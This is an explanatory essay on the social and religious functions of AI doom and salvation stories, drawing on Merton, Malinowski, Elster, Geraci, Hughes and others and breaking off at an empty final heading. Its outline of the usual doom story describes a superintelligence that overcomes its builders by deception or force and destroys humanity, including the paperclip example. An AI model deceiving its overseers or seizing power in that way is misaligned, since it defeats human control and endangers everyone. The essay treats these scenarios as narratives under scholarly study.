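# The social functions of doomsday and salvation narratives about artificial intelligence

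## What are doomsday and salvation stories about AI, and what is a social function?

A doomsday narrative about artificial intelligence (AI) is a story in which AI causes human extinction, permanent loss of human control or the collapse of civilisation. A salvation narrative is a story in which AI frees humanity from disease, poverty, death or some other basic limit. Both are about as old as the field, which got its name in 1955. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (Rehak, 2025) finds predictions of an imminent revolution by thinking machines throughout the seventy years since, often with an apocalyptic undertone. "Apocalyptic" here means expecting an imminent and total change that ends the present order, usually followed by a better world for some or all.

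People can judge these stories as forecasts. Sociologists and anthropologists also study what the stories do for those who tell them and those who listen, such as whether they bring in money or hold a group together. These researchers have to distinguish a story's effects from people's reasons for telling it and from whether it is true, because the three are easy to confuse. For example, the head of an AI company might warn of extinction out of sincere fear. The warning might also raise the company's standing, and it might be correct, but any of these could be true without the others.

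### Four story shapes

The doom story is the simplest, and *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) outlines its usual version. Engineers build a superintelligence, a system far cleverer than the best human minds. It overcomes them by deception, force or persuasion, gains enormous power and destroys everyone. A stock example is a machine told to make paperclips that uses up the Earth's resources, including people, to make them.

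In the salvation story, AI uses the same intelligence to cure disease and provide for people. *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism* (Crockford, 2021) describes believers who see death as a technical problem and think every disease and social ill has a technical remedy. Some of them, the "immortalists", hope to live for ever. Millenarianism is the belief that a collective transformation of the world is coming. Crockford applies the word to both hopes and fears, because people attach both to the same inventions. Several heads of AI companies have published hopeful essays of this kind.

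In a third kind of story, people suffer before they reach paradise. AI takes people's jobs and upends society, then an age of abundance follows in which humans settle other planets or live on as digital minds. Thelot calls the upheaval "a necessary precursor" to the new Eden and compares it to Jewish and Christian accounts of the end times, as the scholar of religion Robert Geraci had done earlier.

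The last shape is a fork, which Schmer-Galunder (2026) summarizes in *Culture in the Code* as "AI will either save or kill us all". The outcome depends on what people do beforehand, usually on whether researchers solve the alignment problem of building a machine whose goals match human ones. Superintelligence brings plenty if they succeed and extinction if they fail.

Thelot's scheme of the AI apocalypse mixes the last two shapes. People lose their jobs on the way to utopia, and a gifted researcher must also avert a risk of extinction. Thelot concludes that the cataclysm is necessary for paradise to arrive, which fits badly with the doom story as Thelot outlines it, since nobody survives to enjoy the result. The shape of the story matters because someone who believes in a fork between ruin and paradise has a reason to act now, and perhaps to back whoever claims to know the safe path, while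 someone who believes ruin is certain has much less reason to do either.

Company leaders tend to tell stories of rescue and the fork. Safety researchers, who study how advanced AI could go wrong, tend to tell stories of doom and the fork, as do activists who campaign for a halt to development. Politicians use either hope or fear, often to support a policy. Critics retell all four shapes to criticise them. Rehak, for example, holds that AI is a tool under human direction and that talk of machines with intentions diverts attention from the organisations that deploy them. Schmer-Galunder argues that "doomers" (an often hostile label for people who expect catastrophe) and "accelerationists" (people who want AI built faster) both assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work, is inevitable. This seems too strong, since anyone who campaigns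 for a halt must think that a halt is possible.

### Manifest and latent functions

In *Social Theory and Social Structure*, Merton (1957) defined the functions of a practice as the consequences that help a specified unit, whether a person, a group or a whole society, to adapt. A function is manifest if the participants intend it, and latent if they neither intend nor recognise it. Merton introduced the two terms because his colleagues kept confusing motives with effects, which he insisted vary independently.

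Merton's best-known example is the Hopi rain ceremony. The ceremony is meant to bring rain, and meteorologists agree that it does not. An observer who considers only that purpose will call it superstition, which Merton thought was name-calling in place of analysis. The ceremony also brings scattered members of a group together for a common activity, which may strengthen their sense of being a group. That would be a latent function, and it could help explain why people perform a ceremony that doesn't bring rain.

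The rain ceremony example needs some care when applied to AI. Merton remarked that social scientists look for latent functions mostly when they already know that a practice cannot achieve its goal, and neglect them elsewhere. A meteorologist knows that the ceremony does not bring rain, but nobody has comparable knowledge about superintelligence. A warning about AI may lead to sensible precautions and also bring the people who issue it closer together. Merton's remarks on propaganda fit AI better. A campaign to stir up patriotic fervour may succeed and also make many people reluctant to disagree openly with official policy. That second effect might suit a government and harm its citizens, which is why Merton wanted analysts to specify who benefits.

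Malinowski's older account, *The Role of Myth in Life*, shows how closely a community can tie a story to a right. It describes the origin myths of the Trobriand Islanders of Papua New Guinea, where he did fieldwork during the First World War. The islanders held that people once lived underground, in villages and clans much like their own. A sister and her brother came up at a particular spot, such as a grotto, a spring or a heap of stones, and took possession of the surrounding land. Under Trobriand law, only the sister's descendants in the female line had rights to that land, its fishing grounds and its crafts. Malinowski called the origin story a "charter" because people appealed to it in quarrels over these rights. He reported that villagers who were defeated in war and driven out by their neighbours still kept their territory, and went back to rebuild once the two sides had made peace.

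The myth did not always match the facts. The Tabalu, the sub-clan of highest rank, ruled several villages where their ancestors had not emerged, largely because Tabalu women had married local headmen and their sons had stayed on and taken over. The rule of emergence gave them no claim to these villages, so the islanders told further stories to provide one. In one, two Tabalu sisters arrive at Omarakana, and the woman who holds the local magic and rights welcomes them. Malinowski judged such incidents "obviously manufactured ad hoc". A charter is also useful to the rivals of people in power. On the island of Vakuta, the Lukuba, a clan that the Tabalu had overshadowed, cited mythological tradition to assert their own superiority over the usurpers.

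Schmer-Galunder applies the idea to Silicon Valley, describing founders who cast themselves as visionary disruptors as "chartering authority". The comparison is suggestive but much looser than the original case, in which a Trobriander could point to the hole, the lineage and the plot of land. Most AI stories also justify a right by what is supposed to happen in the future, rather than by past events as the Trobriand myths do. To support the comparison, one would have to name the right in question (for instance, a right to build a dangerous system before less careful rivals do) and find the people who grant it because of the story.

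### When a useful effect explains a story

Warnings of extinction might draw a community together without persisting for that reason. They might persist because the members believe them or because newspapers like to print them, with the closeness as a by-product.

The philosopher Jon Elster developed this point into a general objection in *Ulysses and the Sirens*. In biology, a trait's usefulness can explain its presence through natural selection, because animals with the trait leave more offspring. Elster argued that societies have no such general mechanism, so we cannot infer that the latent functions of a practice typically sustain it. In his view, a biologist may presume that a feature has a function until someone shows otherwise, but a sociologist has to show it in each case. He named Merton among those misled by biological analogies.

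Elster allowed exceptions, and he later explained how they work in *Explaining Social Behavior*. A cause must come before its effect, so the consequences of a single act cannot explain that act. But when people repeat an act, its consequences on one occasion can make the next occasion more likely. This can happen through reinforcement, when people repeat what has rewarded them, sometimes by deliberate choice and sometimes without noticing, as infants learn to cry because their parents pick them up. It can also happen through selection, when individuals with a certain trait multiply, though no individual changes.

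His example of selection starts with 100 animals, of which 10 forage well and leave 10 surviving offspring each, while the other 90 leave 5 each. If offspring forage as their parents did, the next generation has 100 good foragers out of 550, or about 18 per cent, up from 10 per cent. After a few generations nearly all forage well, though no animal has chosen anything. Something similar could happen among organisations. If groups with a gripping story about AI raise twice as much money, they can hire more people who tell it, and the story spreads even if nobody tailors it to donors. Elster doubted that selection explains much about modern firms, because their circumstances change faster than the unfit ones disappear. The circumstances of AI organisations change at least as fast, so reinforcement is probably the better explanation for them.

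The objection yields a test with three steps:

1. Effect: the story changes something, such as the funds that a laboratory raises or the trust among members of a group.
2. Benefit: the change is good for some identifiable person, group or institution.
3. Feedback: because of that benefit, people go on telling the story, or tell it more widely, than they otherwise would.

An effect that meets all three conditions is a social function in the strict sense. Merton's definition requires benefit but not feedback. Feedback is the hardest condition to meet, and many classic explanations in sociology lack it. Pettit (2000), in *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, lists several, including the claim that religious rituals exist because they promote solidarity. Something has to connect the solidarity with the ritual's survival, and Pettit observes that in most cases there is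 no evidence of what it is.

Pettit nonetheless thinks that functional explanation can be rescued if it has a more modest aim, which is to explain why a practice is resilient. A benefit may explain this even if it did not help start the practice or sustain it so far. An executive might promise cures for every disease out of pure conviction, and the promise might also attract investors. Conviction alone sustains the promise now, but if it wavered, the investors' money might keep the promise going. This is a real explanation, but a demanding one, because it depends on a claim about what would happen in circumstances that may never arise. The dispute remains open, and Kincaid, in *Assessing Functional Explanations in the Social Sciences*, found no consensus among social scientists or philosophers on when functional accounts are legitimate. The three-step test follows the stricter side, which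 seems wise because benefits are so easy to think of in this field.

### Expectations, imaginaries and four candidate functions

The sociology of expectations studies how claims about a technology's future direct money, effort and policy in the present, sometimes long before anyone can check them. Researchers promise a result, a funder pays for the work, competitors hear of the money and join in, and eventually people feel obliged to deliver what was at first only a possibility. Rehak says, for example, that John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and their colleagues introduced the name "artificial intelligence" to present a research programme and raise funds for it. Fears can direct money too, since a forecast of disaster can persuade a funder to pay for safety research. A loop in which promises bring funding and funding brings further promises would supply the feedback that Elster demands, but someone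 still has to show in each case that each step led to the next.

A sociotechnical imaginary is a shared vision of a desirable future reached through technology, one that institutions back and that people perform in public through speeches, budgets and launches. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, two scholars of science and technology, introduced the term in 2009 in a comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. An imaginary is narrower than an expectation, which a single engineer can hold, because it needs a ministry, an industry or a movement behind it. Since the future must be desirable, a doom story is not itself an imaginary, but it can support one by describing the future to avoid. Schmer-Galunder worries that when one vision of AI becomes dominant, people stop conceiving of alternatives and so don't build them. That may well be right, but it is hard to test because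 the evidence would consist of ideas that nobody had.

Four effects of AI stories are the main candidates for social functions. Legitimacy is others' acceptance that a person or institution has the right to decide or lead, and Malinowski's charters are the model for it. Identity is the sense of belonging to a group, which Merton saw in the rain ceremony. Mobilisation is getting people to act, for instance to donate, protest or pass a law. Coping is living with fear and uncertainty. Malinowski also touched on this when he argued that myths of immortality come from dread of death, not from intellectual curiosity about it.

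### A worked example: the extinction statement of 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, released a 22-word warning called the *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signers call for the world to make reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" a "global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement is a doom story that gives only a possible ending, with no probability, date, policy or account of how extinction would come about. The headline of the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) was bolder and put the danger "on Scale with Nuclear War", although the signers had compared the priority of the dangers, not their size.

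The signers included the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bill Gates, the US congressman Ted Lieu and the environmental writer Bill McKibben also signed, but Meta's leaders did not.

The Center for AI Safety said in a preamble that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. It wanted to open up discussion and create "common knowledge" of how many experts were worried, so that each would know that the others knew. An announcement on LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a central concern, expressed the hope of moving the subject "further into the overton window", the range of views that people can hold in public without seeming extreme (*Statement on AI Extinction*). In the press release, Dan Hendrycks,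 the Center's director, called for guardrails, new institutions and global action. Hendrycks also signed the statement, so at least one signer had these aims. The others endorsed only the sentence itself, and the head of an AI company, a congressman and a climate campaigner may have had different reasons for signing.

The statement may have achieved its manifest purpose of giving respectability to researchers who had feared ridicule, but it may also have had other effects. Company heads may have gained a reputation for candour and some free publicity for the power of their products. That gain would be latent if none of them intended or noticed it, and manifest, though undisclosed, if they did intend it. The public list of names may have made it clearer who belonged to the worried camp and who did not. Legislators may have felt pressed to act, and people who had worried alone may have been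 comforted to learn that others shared their concern. The Center's press release also cited a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future, but that result cannot be an effect of the statement because the poll came first.

Showing that any of these effects is a function would take evidence of the effect, the benefit and the feedback. If the proposed effect is respectability for researchers, one could compare how officials and journalists treated the idea of extinction before and after the May 2023 statement, allowing for the attention AI was already getting since the release of the chatbot ChatGPT six months earlier. Evidence of the benefit could include grants, posts and invitations that followed. Evidence of the feedback could include donors who named the statement as their reason for giving, or organisers who wrote another open letter because the last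 one had brought benefits. It would be better still to compare researchers who gained from the statement with equally worried colleagues who gained nothing. If the first group went on warning no more than the second, belief would be enough to explain the warnings.

A company's reasons for warning about AI are easier to judge once the warning starts to work against its interests, for example when legislators cite it in support of rules that bind the company. An executive who keeps giving the warning then is unlikely to be doing so to improve the company's standing with regulators. If the executive stops, that is some evidence that this benefit had kept the story going. But the executive may instead have stopped believing in the danger, and it would take private messages or testimony from the time to tell which.

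## How much do these stories owe to religion?

Scholars of religion often recognise an older religious story in warnings and promises about AI, even though texts such as the 2023 extinction statement mention no god, prophet or scripture. They may mean that the AI story resembles a religious one, descends from one, or serves the same function for the people who tell it. A resemblance can be shown by comparing two texts. Showing descent requires evidence that the later writers took something from the earlier ones, and showing a shared function requires studying the people who believe the stories.

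### Machines in place of God

Robert Geraci argued that these stories descend from religious ones. *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) identifies three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalypses: alienation within the world, desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) names some of the ancient texts, including 1 Enoch, 4 Ezra, the letters of Paul and the Book of Revelation. According to these texts, God would very soon defeat the evil forces that made good people suffer, and then establish a kingdom free of evil. Because sin had tainted human bodies, the saved would receive glorified, angelic ones and live in the kingdom for ever. God had planned all of this in advance.

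Geraci found the same elements in popular science books by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The main ones are Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), and Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The books express alienation from the body, because people learn slowly, forget quickly and have only a few decades to think. For Moravec, the worst aspect of death is the "wanton loss of knowledge and function".

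In these stories, the new world is cyberspace, where intelligent machines live alongside human minds that have left their brains. Each person gets a robot body, and later a virtual one, in place of an angelic body, and can live for ever because software can be copied. Moravec and Kurzweil even expect to raise the dead, because they hold that a person is a pattern in the brain and that an exact enough simulation would be as good as the original. Eventually the minds in cyberspace spread through the cosmos and turn it into an enormous thinking computer.

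In these stories, evolution takes the role that God's plan has in religion. Kurzweil proposed a "law of accelerating returns", under which orderly systems such as human culture improve exponentially. He expects this to lead to the singularity, a point at which machine intelligence surpasses ours and change becomes too fast to foresee. Writers in the group differ on the details. Kevin Warwick, for instance, expects people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies.

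Beliefs about AI closely match Judaeo-Christian ones, and one roboticist even promises the resurrection of the dead. But Geraci also makes the much stronger claim that the AI beliefs are the result of pervasive Judaeo-Christian ones. He concedes that nobody could have predicted the wish to upload minds from a study of ancient Christianity, but insists that we can "clearly see" how the wish arises from apocalyptic traditions. A connection seen only in hindsight is fairly weak evidence that religion produced the wish. Some of the parallels also need no religious explanation, since people can resent forgetting and dying without being influenced by Christian scripture.

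Geraci uses a comparison with Japan to argue that religion makes a difference. In Shinto, an indigenous Japanese tradition, spiritual power (*kami*) can reside in trees, rocks and rivers, and in things people make. When industrial robots first arrived in Japanese factories, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them and workers brought flowers. In 1928 some people offered prayers to a golden automaton that Makoto Nishimura had built to celebrate Emperor Hirohito's accession. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, the potential for buddhahood, though he has also said we can't be sure a robot will ever be conscious. On this view, a robot can be sacred as it is, and people don't have to escape into a machine to be saved. Geraci admits that the work on Japan is tentative and needs much more data. Japan and the United States also differ in many ways besides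 religion, so the contrast suggests that religion has an influence but doesn't separate it from other causes.

Geraci also counts transhumanist groups as religious, whether or not their ideas came from religion. Transhumanists believe that people can use reason and technology to overcome the limits of human lifespan and ability, and their groups generally describe themselves as philosophical or scientific. Geraci uses a definition from the historian of religions David Chidester, for whom people practise religion when they work out what being human means by contrast with higher and lower kinds of being. Chidester also coined the term "authentic fake" for a doubtful religion that does real religious work, such as giving people a sense of transcendence, making their activity meaningful or bringing them together in a community. Geraci thinks the part of transhumanism inspired by Moravec and Kurzweil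 is a clear example, though he credits these writers with intellectual honesty about their spiritual claims. Similarly, Geraci and Robinson hold that entrepreneurs and engineers who advocate a future of immortal, uploaded minds "have engaged in religious work".

Chidester's definition seems too broad to help much in deciding what counts as religion, since it would also include a philosophy seminar on the minds of apes and angels. The list of effects is more useful, because one can check whether a particular group has any of them on its members.

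### Hughes's types of millennial thinking

In *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the sociologist James Hughes defines millennialism as the expectation that the present world will be destroyed and replaced by a perfect one. He calls the impulse "pancultural" and sees it well beyond Judaism and Christianity. Chinese peasants, for example, followed rebel leaders who claimed to be Maitreya, the coming Buddha.

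Hughes starts from three Christian positions that differ over what people have to do. Premillennialists think that life will become terrible before Christ returns and that nobody can change the timing or the outcome, so the best people can do is save souls in the meantime. Amillennialists think that the new age has already begun in some institution, as the early Catholic Church taught about itself. Postmillennialists think that people must build the kingdom first, a belief that inspired campaigns against slavery and alcohol. Hughes finds each position among Marxists too. Some waited for capitalism to collapse on its own, some believed that paradise had already begun in Stalin's Soviet Union, and Leninists held that a revolutionary vanguard had to lead the workers to it. Premillennialism is the most familiar version in the United States, where Pew Research Center found that 20 per cent of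 adults expect Jesus to return after conditions worsen and only 3 per cent after they improve.

Hughes then describes four biases. Two concern how the story ends and two concern who can affect the ending.

| Way of thinking | What believers expect | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Utopian | History leads inevitably to a wonderful outcome | Too much optimism |
| Apocalyptic, in Hughes's narrow sense | History ends in cataclysm | Too much pessimism |
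| Fatalist, common among premillennialists | The end comes whatever people do | Passivity |
| Messianic | One person, group or project has a unique role in securing the new world | Inflated faith in that person, group or project |

Kurzweil shows two of these biases. Hughes calls him uniformly utopian, and also notes that most believers in the singularity treat technological progress as independent of human choices. Kurzweil insisted that the trends he charted had continued unhindered through wars, plagues and depressions. Crockford instead reads the hopeful version of technological millenarianism as a kind of postmillennialism, in which people create the golden age through gradual effort. The difference matters in practice, because it determines whether engineers must build paradise or can simply wait for it. Moravec warned that more capable minds may consume humans who "dally too long on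 slow Earth", a threat Hughes compares to damnation for late adopters.

Hughes does not treat any of this as proof that a forecast is wrong. Great pessimism was reasonable during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Fear can also be useful. Before 1 January 2000, programmers worried that old software would read the year as 1900 and that power plants and air traffic control would fail. Some people bought guns and generators, but governments and companies also spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs and preparations, and many analysts believe this work averted failures. Hughes is more concerned that believers of all four kinds neglect ordinary politics and divide everyone into friends and enemies of the coming world.

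Hughes's examples create a difficulty for Geraci because they show that Japan had an end-times tradition of its own. One of the most successful schools of Japanese Buddhism goes back to Nichiren, a thirteenth-century monk who taught that the world had entered a degenerate age. Yet Geraci found no robot apocalypse in Japan, which suggests that such a tradition is not enough to produce one. Hughes's later article, *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, offers another explanation of why transhumanism resembles religion. It calls transhumanism a modern expression of "ancient and transcultural aspirations". If so, the two are alike because both come from wishes that people have had almost everywhere, rather than because one came from the other.

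### Prophetic memory

Geraci studied authors who wrote at length about immortality. Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh (2026), in *Prophetic memory*, extend the argument to people who seldom or never mention religion, including Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Geoffrey Hinton, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. They argue that these "AI prophets" act like the prophets of the Hebrew Bible, who spoke in times of crisis, warned of disaster and offered a way through it. "Prophetic memory" is their term for a set of templates from the biblical traditions that speakers and audiences share. They borrow the idea of implicit collective memory, which most members of a group use without intending to or noticing, from the memory scholar Astrid Erll. They argue that the AI prophets' statements get their power from these templates, even though the speakers do not know they are using them.

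Their material consists of social media posts, books, interviews and press coverage. They began with figures prominent in the international press in 2023, then followed leads back through the previous decade and forward into 2024. They searched for texts that combined AI with words such as "apocalypse", "doomsday scenarios" and "end times". They also chose texts intuitively, based on how well each expressed the rhetorical strategies they wanted to study. They then read the texts as biblical scholars do, looking for shared themes, and asked what purposes the statements served.

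Some of the comparisons with biblical prophecy are striking. Harari warns that AI could extinguish "the light of consciousness itself", leaving the universe in darkness, and Lagerkvist and colleagues compare this with Jeremiah's vision of an earth in chaos and heavens without light. Other comparisons are weak. In a 2022 interview, Altman predicted that language models would soon seriously challenge Google's search business, using phrases such as "we'll see in the coming years". Lagerkvist and colleagues connect this use of "see" with the Hebrew titles *rō'eh* and *ḥōzeh*, which mean "seer". They concede that the phrase may sound commonplace but argue that it matters who says it. But a central banker who talks about "seeing" lower inflation next year also has authority, and we can understand that statement without comparing it to prophecy.

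Denials also count in favour of the thesis. Harari says he is no prophet, and Lagerkvist and colleagues observe that Amos said the same. If a speaker resembles a prophet both by accepting the title and by refusing it, neither response is evidence of whether the resemblance means anything. The sampling has a similar weakness. A search for AI and "apocalypse" will find apocalyptic talk about AI, but it cannot show how common such talk is or whether people in other industries talk differently. Lagerkvist and colleagues say they did not aim for a comprehensive survey. Their readings are best taken as a hypothesis about where the language comes from and why it impresses people.

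### Likeness is not descent

Scholars had much the same dispute in the twentieth century about communism and Nazism. Eric Voegelin argued in 1938 that such movements had adopted the apocalyptic hopes of the Middle Ages. Karl Löwith argued in 1949 that the modern belief in progress came from Jewish and Christian ideas about the end of history. Ben Jones recounts the dispute in *The Hazards of Studying Secular Apocalyptic Thought*, a chapter of *Apocalypse without God*, and thinks later scholars have largely ignored the two best replies.

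The political theorist Judith Shklar replied in 1965 that historians of ideas usually get closer to the truth by drawing distinctions than by looking for continuities. She denied that communists were millennialists because they did not promise eternal salvation, which she considered essential to millennialism. A year later the philosopher Hans Blumenberg pointed to a difference in form. Christians expected an event to break into history from outside, while believers in progress extrapolate from what is already happening within it.

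These objections apply to some AI stories more than others. Moravec and Kurzweil promise eternal life, so they come much closer to Shklar's idea of millennialism than Marx did. Like Blumenberg's believers in progress, Kurzweil extrapolates, in his case from trends in computing, but he also describes the result as "a rupture in the fabric of human history", which sounds more like an event from outside history. An executive who predicts that AI will speed up drug discovery promises neither eternal life nor a rupture, so there is little reason to call that prediction apocalyptic.

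Blumenberg also complained that people used the idea of secularised religion as a weapon. Calling a modern belief a disguised religious one suggests that it is borrowed, dishonest or irrational, without arguing against it. Jones finds the same tactic in more recent work, including John Gray's *Black Mass*, which attributes apocalyptic religion to Jacobins, Bolsheviks, Nazis, neoconservatives and Islamic terrorists. Any side in the AI dispute can do this, because opponents can call hopeful engineers a cult and worried ones doomsday preachers. Lagerkvist and colleagues also take a side. They call their subjects "pastoral bros" and want to unsettle the industry's vision of the future, which doesn't make them wrong but does give them a motive to find religion in it.

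Jones's main objection is that images resembling those of a religious apocalypse do not prove religious influence. A text under that influence will probably contain such images, but a text can also contain them for other reasons. Inferring the influence from the images is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Jones gives the example of an October 2001 speech in which President George W. Bush said that terrorists might "burrow deeper into caves". The scholars Bruce Lincoln and Alison McQueen heard an allusion to Revelation, where the powerful hide in caves from God's wrath. Jones prefers the simpler explanation that the Taliban were hiding in caves.

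Jones proposes to guard against such readings by counting only cases in which a secular thinker explicitly mentions religious apocalyptic texts, figures or concepts, and he concentrates on thinkers who find something appealing in them. Friedrich Engels meets this test because he praised the Reformation preacher Thomas Müntzer and read Müntzer's kingdom of God as a communist ideal. Jones accepts that the test will miss some real influences. When a thinker fails it, Jones concludes only that "we cannot know" whether there was an influence.

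### Kurzweil, Thiel, Altman and Amodei

It is unclear whether Kurzweil drew on religious ideas about the apocalypse. Geraci reports that he described his work as a "spiritual quest" in 1999 and wrote of the need for a new religion in 2005. Both remarks are religious, but neither refers to an apocalypse. *The Singularity Is Near* comes closer with a joke photograph of Kurzweil holding a sign with the book's title, like a street preacher announcing the end of the world. The photograph shows that he knew about the resemblance, but not that he got his ideas from preachers, and he may equally have meant it to disarm critics who had noticed the likeness. The link to religion is clearer for some of his fellow believers. Hughes reports that the futurist John Smart often compares his vision of a global mind with the writings of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit palaeontologist who expected humanity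 to reach union with God at an "Omega Point". The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has used "Omega" as a name for the singularity.

The investor Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and Palantir, draws openly on Christian ideas about the Antichrist. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) describes, from recordings, four lectures he gave on the subject for the ACTS 17 Collective, a Christian non-profit group. He has since returned to it in Paris, Rome and Nashville. According to Fortune (2026), Thiel describes the modern Antichrist as a self-described protector who offers peace, safety and an end to technological risk, and he says humanity must choose between a one-world state and Armageddon. He told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that the Antichrist takes over because "you talk about Armageddon nonstop" and then present regulation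 as the answer. Lonsdale's *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* quotes this interview with approval.

Thiel's story therefore reverses the usual doom story by making the people who warn about AI part of the danger. He has called critics of technology and AI "legionnaires of the Antichrist", a phrase that The Week's *Religion* takes from the Washington Post. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) reported that in October 2026 he said Barack Obama and Pope Leo were exploiting public dislike of AI, and that he described regulation as a move towards a single world government. Religious opponents have objected to this use of scripture. Father Paolo Benanti, a former adviser on AI to Pope Francis, compared Thiel's plan for lectures near the Vatican to a "theological regime change", according to e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist*. The essay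 itself makes the harsher charge that Thiel manipulates the figure of the Antichrist to represent his business competitors.

Thiel's explicit references to the Bible show that he draws on it to present his view, but not that he got the view from it. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* that Thiel has argued for thirty years, on political and economic grounds, that the regulatory state is the main obstacle to technological progress. Someone who had only heard his economic arguments could have predicted most of his politics. Thiel also fits poorly with a claim by Lagerkvist and colleagues. They include him in their list of AI intermediaries, but write that none of their subjects explicitly ties himself to the Jewish and Christian prophetic traditions.

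By Jones's rule, we cannot know whether biblical apocalypses influenced Altman, because none of his statements that Lagerkvist and colleagues quote mentions a prophet, a scripture or a last judgement. In 2017 he called for a return to optimism through technological abundance. In 2022 he wrote that people could cure all diseases and colonise space, and in 2024 he told an audience in Davos that he had "a lot of empathy" for the world's nervousness about companies like OpenAI. He also signed the 2023 extinction statement, which compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but people can fear those without any religious influence.

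Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which describes how AI might defeat disease and poverty, objects to AI leaders who talk as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation. Amodei adds that it is dangerous to see technological goals in essentially religious terms. He refers to religion explicitly, but without the approval that makes Engels such a clear case, so the essay is poor evidence of a debt. It does show that at least one company head has noticed the pattern and tries to avoid it, though people can still fall into a pattern they are trying to avoid.

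### How one could detect a hidden influence

The prophetic-memory thesis cannot pass Jones's test, because Lagerkvist and colleagues define the memory as implicit. If Altman quoted Isaiah with approval, the debt would be explicit and so would not be an example of what they describe. If he never mentions Isaiah, that fits their thesis, but it fits equally well with Isaiah having had no influence on him. Jones makes a related point against McQueen, who also thinks that people under apocalyptic influence mostly don't notice it. If the speaker cannot detect the influence, it is hard to see why a later reader would do better.

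It would be unfair to dismiss the thesis on this ground alone, because people pick up plenty of phrases and plots without remembering where they found them. Shared details would be some evidence of borrowing if they were distinctive enough. Jones notes that Revelation's plagues, two beasts and thousand-year kingdom are much more characteristic of it than its caves. Darkness and ruin are common to all sorts of disaster stories, but a prediction that repeated an unusual sequence of events from Revelation would be hard to explain without some contact with it.

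Letters, drafts, sermons heard in childhood or a speechwriter's later admission might also show how a biblical pattern reached a particular speaker. Researchers would have to consider whether the speaker picked it up from other AI writers. Geraci surveyed robotics enthusiasts, partly through a hobby website, and found that 30 per cent had read at least one of the books he calls apocalyptic. At Carnegie Mellon, quite a few graduate students knew the ideas from science fiction. Someone who takes the idea of the singularity from a novel may be repeating a religious pattern at third hand, or just an idea from the novel.

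Researchers could also compare speakers. If biblical templates matter, AI leaders who grew up with the Bible should use prophetic forms more often than equally optimistic or worried leaders who did not, and coders who don't know who is speaking should detect the difference. The claim about audiences is easier to test. Researchers could give people the same forecast in prophetic and plain language and see whether the prophetic version persuades listeners who know the Bible more than it persuades those who don't. Lagerkvist and colleagues report neither comparison, so their thesis remains possible but largely untested.

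### The experience of rapid technical change

A rival explanation is that people tell doom stories because they have seen what technology can do. Ben Landau-Taylor argues for this in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, mainly from the timing of such fears. Christians had told stories of the end for centuries, but he finds no popular fear that technology would destroy civilisation when the Industrial Revolution began around the 1770s. In the late nineteenth century, intellectuals worried that coal would run out and industry would stop, but the public took little notice. The fear became widespread only after the First World War, when machine guns and mass transport had helped to kill on a scale nobody living had seen. In 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former British prime minister, told parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, chiefly through attacks from the air.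 Later generations feared nuclear weapons, overpopulation, pollution and global warming before they feared AI.

Landau-Taylor also stresses two differences from Christian millenarianism. Christian believers expected a permanent utopia rather than simple destruction, and they expected Christ to bring it about. A religious tradition that was present all along also cannot by itself explain why the fear spread when it did. The early history of the singularity fits his account as well. Crockford traces the idea to a conversation between the mathematicians John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam, both of whom had worked on the atomic bomb. As Ulam recalled in 1958, they talked about the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as before, an idea they could have drawn from the previous few decades without scripture.

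The dates are less tidy than Landau-Taylor's outline suggests. Beard and Torres's *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* traces the idea of human extinction from natural causes back to artists and scientists of the late nineteenth century. The war therefore did not create the idea, though it may still have made the fear popular, as Landau-Taylor argues. His evidence also contains a good deal of scripture. He quotes T. A. Rickard, who warned in 1932 that modern weapons might destroy civilisation. Rickard's fear seems to have come from the war, but he expressed it in biblical terms, asking whether people would follow the Gadarene swine down the slope and comparing the warning of history to Daniel's before King Belshazzar. Daniel is one of the Bible's apocalyptic books, so Rickard arguably passes Jones's test, although the story of Belshazzar's feast is about the fall of one king, not the end of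 the world.

Something similar may be true of AI, though more so for some stories than others. The plain extinction story has the weakest religious precedent. Hughes found few religious movements that expected an end with nothing after it, and even in the Norse myth of Ragnarök, where gods and humans are defeated, a new earth emerges and a few survivors live in peace. He thinks the idea of a final cataclysm became popular only in more secular times, particularly after the invention of nuclear weapons. Promises of immortality, resurrection and a transformed universe have much closer religious parallels. Landau-Taylor's account does little to explain these promises, since nobody in 1918 had seen technology raise the dead. Geraci's argument from inheritance and Hughes's argument from common human wishes both remain plausible here, and the similarity alone is not enough to decide between them.

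### Similar stories may do similar work

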